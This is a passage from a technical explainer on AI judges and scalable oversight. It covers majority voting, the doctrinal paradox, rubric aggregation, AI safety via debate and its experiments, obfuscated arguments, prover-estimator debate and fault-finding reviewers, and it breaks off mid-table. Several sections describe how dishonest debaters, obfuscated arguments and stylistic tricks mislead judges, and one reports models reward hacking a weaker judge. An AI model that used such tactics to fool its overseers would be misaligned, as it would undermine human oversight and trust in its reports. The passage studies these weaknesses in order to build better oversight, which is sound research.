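A paragraph doesn't always make the judge more lenient. On the security reports, 12 model-written checks passed about 4% of correct reports in either format. The judge seems to have overlooked doubtful inferences in the RAGTruth answers, but when a report lacked a recommendation that the paragraph required, the omission was too obvious to miss.

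### Chains and repeated votes

A chain of calls involves the same multiplication. If all ten stages must be right, and each is right 95% of the time when the earlier ones were, the whole chain is right about 60% of the time. This calculation doesn't assume the stages are independent, because the 95% is the rate for cases where the earlier stages were right.

The two 60% figures mean different things, however. With parallel checks that must all pass, false alarms reject good work, but each extra check is another chance to catch bad work. In a chain, a mistake can lead the final verdict to reject good work or approve bad work. If an early summary omits the warfarin, every later stage may approve the dangerous reply, and adding stages won't help unless one of them returns to the original. An early stage can limit the damage by reporting doubt instead of guessing, as the fact-checkers did when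 they labelled a claim "unverified".

Repeating a judgment and taking a vote can reduce errors. If each of n independent verdicts is right with probability p, and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k verdicts from n. This formula is the basis of Condorcet's jury theorem, which *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies to repeated answers from AI models. If p is 80%, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time.

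By the same formula, voting makes the correct verdict less likely when p is below one half. Suppose a judge rejects the original medicines reply only 40% of the time because it usually doesn't consider the interaction. A vote of five rejects the reply 32% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2% of the time. Voting makes the verdict on each reply more consistent by favouring the answer the judge usually gives, even when that answer is wrong.

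Different models can share a bias too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) describes three models checking the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by people with lung disease. The models could have called the evidence conflicting, but their majority verdict was "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96. The panel gave one-sided verdicts like this on 28 of 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting.

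Majority voting can also overrule the one judge who notices a problem. If only one judge in three flags the bleeding risk, the medicines reply will pass. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had panels of models look for faulty steps in written reasoning. Requiring a majority to flag each faulty step produced few false alarms, but four mixed panels found only 38% to 63% of the faults.

### A majority for each premise but not for the conclusion

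Panels have a further problem when they judge several connected questions, because the result can depend on what they vote on. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, discuss this in courts, where it is known as the doctrinal paradox. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and three judges decide as follows:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
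|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the defendant wins by two votes to one if the court votes on liability, but loses if it votes on each premise and then applies the law. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call these the conclusion-driven and premise-driven approaches.

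Mongin (2018) explains why it's hard to give up either method. Voting on the conclusion respects the judges' final opinions, while voting on the premises gives the court a rationale for its decision. Kornhauser and Sager argue that neither is always better. They suggest that judges vote on which method to use, after discussing factors such as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more and how serious the consequences would be.

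The choice also affects accuracy. Suppose each judge decides each premise correctly 80% of the time, and all the errors are independent. These are the chances that a three-judge court reaches the right conclusion:

| The facts | Vote on each premise | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true | 80% | 70% |
| One premise is true and the other is false | 91% | 93% |

Voting on each premise is better at recognising a case where every premise holds, while voting on the conclusion is slightly better at rejecting a case where only one premise fails. For example, if the premises are "every statement is true" and "the reply warns of the serious risks", voting on the premises passes more good replies but also a few additional dangerous ones.

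### List and Pettit's impossibility result

List and Pettit show that the problem also arises outside courts. In one example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises, so the group accepts every premise by two votes to one, yet all three oppose the plan. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

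They then ask whether a better voting rule could avoid it. Suppose at least two people judge two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are

- complete: they accept either each proposition or its negation;
- consistent: they never accept both a proposition and its negation;
- deductively closed: they accept every listed proposition that follows from the ones they accept.

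List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always produce group judgments with these same properties while satisfying three further conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on how the individuals judged that proposition, and the same rule applies to every proposition.

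Changing the size of the majority therefore doesn't solve the problem. If the court required unanimity, it would avoid the contradiction but leave every question in the contract case open, so its judgments would be incomplete.

A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. The premise-driven approach gives up systematicity, because the group votes only on the premises. Letting one person decide gives up anonymity. A group can also avoid the problem if its members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of members, majority voting then always matches the judgments of the person in the middle. But this gives up universal domain, since nothing ensures that such an ordering exists.

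### Which model panels face the paradox

*AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for grading AI work, uses a premise-driven procedure. A panel of models votes on each criterion, each criterion that a majority approves adds its weight to a score, and the work passes if the score reaches a threshold. If the threshold requires every criterion, three models voting like the judges in the contract case would pass work that two of them would have rejected.

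The paradox doesn't arise when one judge gives one verdict on each criterion because, as Mongin points out, the two methods then give the same result. A single judge that accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion has contradicted itself. The paradox also doesn't arise when a different judge handles each criterion, since there is no vote to take on any of them.

Several runs of a single model can produce the paradox if each run judges the whole rubric, because each run then gives its own overall verdict, as a panel member would. With isolated calls, a run on one criterion isn't matched with any particular run on another. The developer can still take a majority on each criterion, but there are no individual overall verdicts to compare with the result.

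Averages avoid the conflict as long as the final score is a weighted sum. Averaging the judges' scores on each criterion and then adding up the averages gives the same result as adding up each judge's scores and then averaging the totals. With medians, the two orders can give different results. If three judges score two criteria (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the medians for the criteria add up to 2, but the median of the judges' totals is 1. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, nevertheless uses medians because an average of yes/no scores can produce a value that no judge gave.

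Even averages fail when the quantities have a more complicated relationship. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) discusses this problem for expert panels. Suppose a reply's risk is the likelihood of harm multiplied by the harm's severity. One judge rates both at 1, for a risk of 1, and another rates both at 3, for a risk of 9. Their average risk is 5, but multiplying their average likelihood by their average severity gives 4.

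If three judges voted at random on two premises, the paradox would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, or about 9%. Real votes aren't random, so the rate on real panels is uncertain, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. A developer whose judges score whole rubrics can measure how often it occurs by computing the result both ways from the same answers.

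### When criteria conflict and nobody has set the weights

A rubric often lists criteria without saying which should prevail when they conflict. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of two answers to a question about how to get to campus. One names two travel options and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. The first answer meets two of the four criteria, and the second meets the other two. If the two criteria the first answer meets have a weight of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

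A judge that picks a winner here has to add a premise about what matters more. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't state that premise. Their test for a justified winner sets x_k to 1 if only answer A meets criterion k, to −1 if only answer B does, and to 0 otherwise. The rubric supports A only if

Σ w_k x_k > 0

for every set of weights w_k the rubric allows. If it allows any positive weights, A must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none, a condition known as strict Pareto dominance.

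By this standard, a rubric without weights doesn't support choosing the curt medicines reply over the original, because the original is more courteous. Almost everyone would choose the curt reply anyway, on the added premise that its advantages outweigh the loss of courtesy. Such a premise can be reasonable, but a developer who can't see it also can't notice when the judge adds a worse one.

To test whether judges stay within the rubric, Pan and colleagues used 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, scored on five yes/no criteria. In 1,345 pairs, each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion. The judges received the exact criterion results, so they had nothing left to assess. Their instructions were to apply strict Pareto dominance, to return "underdetermined" when the criteria conflicted, and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

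Six open-weight models with reasoning turned off still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. They made no mistakes on the other 2,855 pairs, where one answer dominated or the two were equal. When Pan and colleagues swapped the labels A and B, many of the choices changed. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer both times, and it was always the one that met more criteria, so the models had in effect used the majority rule that the instructions forbade.

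In a similar test, three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. This suggests that current judges can reliably apply a stated rule when they have the criterion results, but that ability doesn't help them when the rubric has no rule.

GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger reasoning model, judged the answers themselves with and without such a rule. With the rule, it never picked a winner in 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. Without one, it picked a winner in 176, and in 119 of those it didn't state the premise behind its choice. The judge also returned only a verdict when it had the rule, so this difference in output format may explain part of the change.

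A model can follow the rule and still get the criterion verdicts wrong. On 23 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers, four human raters agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness favored different answers. GPT-6.1-sol had the strict rule and saw each pair in both orders, yet it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses. Every choice was consistent with its own criterion verdicts, in which one answer dominated, so it had resolved the conflict before applying the aggregation rule.

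People also disagree about the scores on individual criteria. When Pan and colleagues applied the Pareto rule to each rater's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they replaced each rater's scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8%. A developer who wants to predict one person's preferences therefore needs that person's own scores on the criteria as well as the weights they give them.

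A developer who needs more decisions can set a range for each criterion's weight instead of choosing exact weights. In a separate set of 30,425 human comparisons with four criteria, strict Pareto dominance picked a winner in 78.0% of cases and contradicted 0.9% of the raters' overall choices. Pan and colleagues then let each criterion's weight vary between 20% and 40%. This settled another 756 comparisons, mostly those where one answer won on three criteria and lost on one. These new verdicts contradicted the raters 3.9% of the time.

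They also tried a version in which safety could have up to 55% of the weight. An answer that won on everything except safety no longer won automatically, which left 238 comparisons undecided. If the original medicines reply beat a safer reply on three other criteria, for example, the comparison would be undecided, and a person could decide whether those three were worth the risk of bleeding.

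## Debate: judging through two opposed advocates

A rubric sets what the judge will check before judging starts. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides, and their arguments determine what the judge considers. If one model argues that the medicines reply is safe, its opponent can win by bringing up the bleeding, even if nobody thought to put it in a rubric.

### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. It has five steps:

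1. Two models receive a question.
2. Each model states its answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge, who may know much less than the models, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Nobody assigns the models a side, so both may give the same answer. A trained model can also answer without a debate, because the debates are meant for training.

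Suppose the question is whether the medicines reply is safe to follow. The first model says yes, and the second points to the missing warning about bleeding. When the first replies that the risk matters only at high doses, the second quotes the ibuprofen leaflet, which tells people on warfarin not to take it and makes no exception for low doses. The judge now only has to read one sentence of a leaflet to settle what began as a broad question about safety.

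Debate splits a judgment into sub-questions, and the debaters choose which one the judge decides. Factored cognition would give every step of an argument to a worker, whereas a debate follows a single branch. If each claim rests on three others and the argument is five levels deep, there are 243 claims (3^5) at the bottom, and the debate reaches one of them. The judge can ignore the other 242 because the opponent could have attacked any of them and chose this one.

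Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how much work this can save. Suppose a model gives the number of primes below about a million and the number in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent identifies which. The model then splits that half in the same way. After 20 halvings only one number is left, so the judge checks whether that number is prime instead of testing about a million.

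The general version treats the judge as a quick calculation H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The first debater can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, the first debater has an opening statement and, for every reply the opponent could make, a further statement that keeps it on course to convince the judge. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With one model and no opponent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

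Real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes, so the method depends on the unproven assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds. They also worry that a debate follows one line of argument, while many judgments require weighing several kinds of evidence. A debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary, but they aren't sure this works when the parts can't be weighed separately and added together.

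In their own experiment, a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two players then argued for different digits, one of them the true one, and took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance, so about half the gain over random pixels came from requiring that commitment.

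### Opposition or extra information

Most early experiments with language used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't or had too little time to read it. This imitates a judge who knows less than the debaters, but it also means that debaters can help both by exposing each other's errors and by simply showing the judge parts of the story.

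The first results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and two possible answers. Some people saw only the story, some also saw short extracts that writers had chosen to support each answer, and some saw the extracts and the writers' arguments as well. People did worst with the story alone and best with the extracts but no arguments.

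One explanation was that the writers hadn't answered each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had five minutes and also saw counterarguments. They were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and counterarguments, and 74.8% with extracts alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arguments didn't help, but having two sides may still have, since the extracts came from writers on both sides.

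Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, reported the first clear success with people as judges. The judges could read only the short quotes from the story that the debaters revealed. Most of the debaters were students from a university debating team. For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser assigned to defend one answer, which is the right one half of the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

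Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), so the amount of text the judge saw doesn't explain this gain. The gain depended on which parts the judge saw. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and an opponent would have quoted that evidence.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage: judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, which left little for an opponent to expose. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person did.

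Language models soon became more useful debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that seemed most persuasive. Judges again saw none of the story except quotes, which a program checked against the text.

| What the judge received | Model judge | Human judges |
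|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

Debate recovered much of what the judge lost by not reading the story. But when Khan and colleagues gave the model judge only the quotes, it did much better than with both quotes and arguments. It did worse with arguments and no checked quotes. As in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, the evidence helped, while the arguments mostly gave the wrong side a chance to mislead.

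Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. A consultant who defends a wrong answer half the time gives the judge no reason to trust the recommendation, and nobody would choose such an adviser. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human approval, where a model learns to sound right whether or not it is.

A fairer comparison gives the judge an advocate for each answer but doesn't let the advocates respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did this in two ways. In one, the judge considered each advocate separately and a program combined the results. In the other, the judge read both together.

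| What the judge received | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Both advocates, judged separately | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Both advocates, judged together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single advocate by nine points on both kinds of question. On the easier questions, nearly all of that gain came from hearing both sides. On the harder ones, debate scored 3.7 points higher than having the judge read two separate cases side by side. Splitting the judgment lowered the score here, since judging the two cases apart scored about three points below reading them together.

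### When the judge can see everything

Debate looks useful when a story is hidden from the judge, partly because the judge has no other way to get the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested debate on nine tasks, only three of which involved an article the judge couldn't see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

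On the tasks with hidden articles, debate beat both consultancy and no help for every judge but the weakest. Every judge did best when it could read the article itself. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, debate still beat consultancy but barely beat asking the judge directly. GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse with debate.

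Kenton and colleagues also had the consultant defend the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to how people use a model. The consultant was right on most questions, but judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some right ones, so overall accuracy often didn't improve. Debate could still be the better source of training rewards, because a model rewarded for convincing mistakes will learn to make more of them.

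Results with newer models are more favourable to debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a programming or logic problem and defend its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the exchange. In the baseline, the first model defended its solution without a critic. The table gives the change in macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 on right and wrong solutions.

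| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The third gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, but the first three are too large to be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from judges recognising wrong solutions they would otherwise have passed. Replacing the critic with a second defender didn't produce the same gain on the programming tasks, which suggests the extra computation wasn't responsible.

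In the pairs where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the dispute instead of working through the problem. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%. Adding an advocate can therefore make a judge less thorough. Because the study covered only five pairs, the two conditions for debate helping are only a promising hypothesis.

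The rebuttals had no measurable benefit. Judges gained as much from the critic's opening statement alone as from the full debate, and their verdicts were the same in 94% to 99% of cases. Older studies had similar results. Kenton and colleagues saw no effect from cutting three rounds to one, Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds didn't help judges, and the self-play study found one round as good as two.

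This fits poorly with the theory that successive replies narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it, but none of these experiments really tests that theory. Khan and colleagues point out that the original proposal has the judge settle one small part of the dispute, while their own judges read the whole transcript. The problems were also short enough that one good objection could reach the deciding point. In the medicines debate, for example, the second statement already mentions the bleeding.

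Recent studies with human judges are more encouraging than those with model judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims before and after hearing from AI advocates. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single consultant. Measuring accuracy beforehand matters because many participants would have been right without any help.

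*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found mixed results for model judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Developers therefore can't assume that a protocol that helps human judges will also help a model used in their place.

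All of these studies measure verdicts, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests this by training a strong model on rewards from a fixed, weaker judge. It reports that debate reduces reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Judging the answer or the advocate

A judge who reads a debate about the medicines reply has to assess both the reply and how well each side argued. Ideally, the better answer produces the better argument. Khan and colleagues found that debaters won more often when defending the right answer, and that this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues also found that the right answer was easier to defend, but the advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters'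 skill.

Both studies used models that developers had trained to be honest, which may have made the debaters worse at lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. Its questions were subjective, with no correct answer, so the more persuasive side was no truer than the other.

Without an opponent, true answers may be only slightly more persuasive than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had people discuss factual questions with a single model. When people weren't confident initially, the model persuaded them of false answers as easily as true ones. False answers were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. Debate is supposed to make up for this by having an opponent raise objections, but the judge must still recognise a good one.

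Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can defeat that safeguard. In their debates about detective stories, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or anchor the reader on an early point. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and chose which suspect was guilty.

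The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, plus or minus about six. This happened whether the suspect was guilty or innocent, so the judges were partly responding to the advocacy. No single technique had a statistically reliable effect, though all four estimates were in the same direction. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so an ordinary wordy speech might have a smaller effect.

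Speaking order seemed to matter more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were equal in size, that would be about 52% overall, barely better than chance. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so the gap could also have arisen because the two stories in which the truthful side went first were easier.

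People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits the finding that quotes help more than arguments. It doesn't prove that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, since better judges may look for it anyway.

Model judges have similar weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that their judges preferred longer arguments even when those arguments were worse, so they set strict word limits. They also ran each debate twice with the order swapped, and the judge sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often favoured one position in the order, more so in debates than when answering directly. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one answer on average, but any particular verdict can still depend on the order.

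The rules of debate can also require the judge to assess how well each side argues. Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by refuting one of the other side's points, even if that side made other good points. Suppose the critic of the medicines reply correctly says that it omits the bleeding risk, then adds that the combination is always fatal. The opponent refutes the exaggeration and wins, so the judge sides with a dangerous reply. Over many rounds of training, debaters learn from this rule not to exaggerate, but the verdict on this reply is wrong.

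The result also depends on which options are debated. The medicines reply should win a debate about whether its statements are true but lose one about whether it is safe to follow. Debaters can discover a sub-question that no rubric contained, but only within the question they were given. Both options can also be bad. Michael and colleagues traced 13% of the mistakes in their debates to faulty questions, including some whose supposedly correct answer was plainly wrong.

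### Flaws that neither side can find

The prime-counting debate works because the opponent can tell which half of the range has the wrong count. But in the obfuscated arguments Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, neither debater can tell which claim is false.

Their standard example, also about primes, is a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Quick mathematical tests can show that the number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. Finding the divisors is very hard, and much of modern cryptography depends on that difficulty.

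A dishonest debater says that the number is prime because it has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. If the smaller divisor is the only one in the range, exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can only guess which one. The dishonest debater then splits the half the honest debater picked in two and makes the same pair of claims about it. It takes about 1,000 halvings to reach a single number, and one wrong guess leaves the honest debater attacking a true claim. The chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 2^1000.

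In this case the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead, but a dispute about medicine or economics may have no such shortcut. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so these arguments are easy to produce.

Changing how the judge treats an error that the opponent can't locate doesn't solve the problem. If the judge accepts any argument in which the opponent can't find a specific error, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge instead rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists it contains an error somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat any long, honest argument by making that claim.

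Earlier changes to debate dealt with other weaknesses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination, which penalises a debater for contradicting an earlier claim. That would help with a phrase like "as directed", which changed its meaning between steps of the ibuprofen argument, but an obfuscated argument can be fully consistent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces the computation an honest debater needs, which in the original theory could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Its protocols keep that computation manageable even if the dishonest debater has exponentially more computing time.

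### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed a protocol aimed at obfuscation itself, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025). The opponent no longer has to say which claim is false. The debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover breaks the main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
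3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The debaters repeat the process on that claim, until they reach a question simple enough for the judge to answer.

A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose the prover's argument needs 100 claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 99%. The prover now has to find an estimate to attack. Calling a randomly chosen estimate too low will be correct 99 times in 100, but only by one percentage point. The other time, the claim is false and the estimate was too high by 99 points. The errors cancel out:

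0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0

So the prover can't expect to gain by challenging any of the estimates. If the judge treats the 100 estimates as independent, the chance that all the claims are true is only 37% (0.99^100), which means the prover's argument hasn't established its conclusion, and the estimator wins without finding the flaw. This result depends on the prover knowing no more than the estimator about which claim is false. A prover that did know could challenge a true claim, but then a comparable estimator should also be able to learn to tell the false claim from the true ones.

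Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. This removes the advantage a dishonest debater could gain through obfuscation, by quickly creating a problem that nobody could solve.

The main condition is stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates mustn't change the conclusion. Suppose the prover is honest and all 100 claims are true, but an estimator gives each one a 99% probability. Each estimate is off by only one point, which is hard to prove, yet the judge again arrives at 37% and rejects a true conclusion. The honest prover needs an argument that survives such errors, such as one whose conclusion holds if at least 90 of the 100 claims are true, which is almost certain when each has a 99% probability.

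The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence better than those that depend on a long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold. It also needs a judge who answers the simplest questions correctly, and debaters whose training has brought them close to their best strategies. The proof doesn't show that training will do that, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, has to assume it separately.

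## Reviewers with different roles, panels and cascades

A developer can have several judges assess the work directly instead of using two advocates. Reviewers with different roles each answer a different question. For the medicines reply, one call might look for false statements, another for missing warnings and a third for confusing wording. In a panel, three models might each decide whether the reply is safe to follow, and the majority verdict is used. In a cascade, a cheap judge answers first and passes only the cases it is uncertain about to a stronger one.

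Giving reviewers different roles can help just by adding questions. Panels and cascades repeat the same question, so they help only if the judges make different mistakes.

### Telling a judge to find faults

A judge can answer "Is this reply good?" with yes, but "Find the flaws in this reply" implies that there are some. A judge given the second instruction would be more likely to notice the missing warning about bleeding. It might also criticize a safe reply for not explaining how warfarin works.

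Telling a model to look for errors does help it find real ones. According to *FLAWS* (2025), Liu and Shah showed in 2023 that models were poor at finding flaws when they reviewed a paper as a whole, but did better when told to look for errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a prompt that emphasised verification raised two models' detection of errors in manuscripts from 12.1% to 22.2%.

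Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured the false alarms as well. They showed five models programming tasks with either a correct or a buggy solution. A short prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A longer one also told the model to explain and fix the code if the answer was no. These are the results for three of the models on one set of Python tasks:

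| Model | Correct code rejected: short prompt | Correct code rejected: long prompt | Buggy code accepted: short prompt | Buggy code accepted: long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

On a larger set of tasks, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs with the short prompt. With the long prompt, it rejected nearly all of them, but it also rejected 267 additional correct programs. In 14% of the wrong rejections that came with written reasons, the models invented a requirement, much as the model-written security checks required recommendations nobody had requested. In another 48%, they claimed that the logic was wrong when it wasn't.

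The order of the steps may be part of the problem. The long prompt asked for the verdict first, and for an explanation only if the verdict was no. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested the order directly on code that describes hardware. Asking for the reason before the verdict raised the accuracy of three models by eight points on average. Asking them to trace the logic after the verdict didn't help. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) recommends dropping the request for a fix and having the model list the requirements before it checks the code.

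Models can be too strict even when the question is neutral. Mahmud gave 12 models 114 correct and 114 buggy hardware modules and asked whether each was correct or buggy. In total, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. But models aren't too strict on every task. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge answers to mathematics and general reasoning questions, and in 60–65% of the best three judges' errors, the judge accepted a wrong answer.

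Some apparent false alarms are correct. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims for models to pick up, then looked at answers that avoided the planted claim but that a judge flagged anyway. A human check of 25 of these flags found that 22 pointed to a different, real error and none was clearly a false alarm. Mistaking correct flags for false alarms is less of a worry with Mahmud's modules, because the correct modules had passed their tests.

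### Roles in peer review

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* tested the AAAI-26 reviewer, which has a separate stage for each aspect of a paper, by planting 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Each stage was better than the others at catching the kind of error it was designed to find.

Combining the stages lost some of their findings. The significance stage caught 53% of significance errors, but the final review included only 45%. That was still well above the 26% that a single prompt caught.

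The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the roles. The system made at least eight calls for each paper and could run code and search the web, while the baseline used a single prompt. The test also didn't measure false alarms. Surveyed authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors, but also thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

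Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared a system of this kind with a stronger baseline. Their reviewer, SKEPTHICAL, has separate modules for general problems, mathematics, numbers and citations. For the baseline, they gave single models one long prompt containing the instructions for all of these roles. They tested both on 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, with 357 planted errors in total.

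| Reviewer | Errors found in astrophysics | Errors found in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
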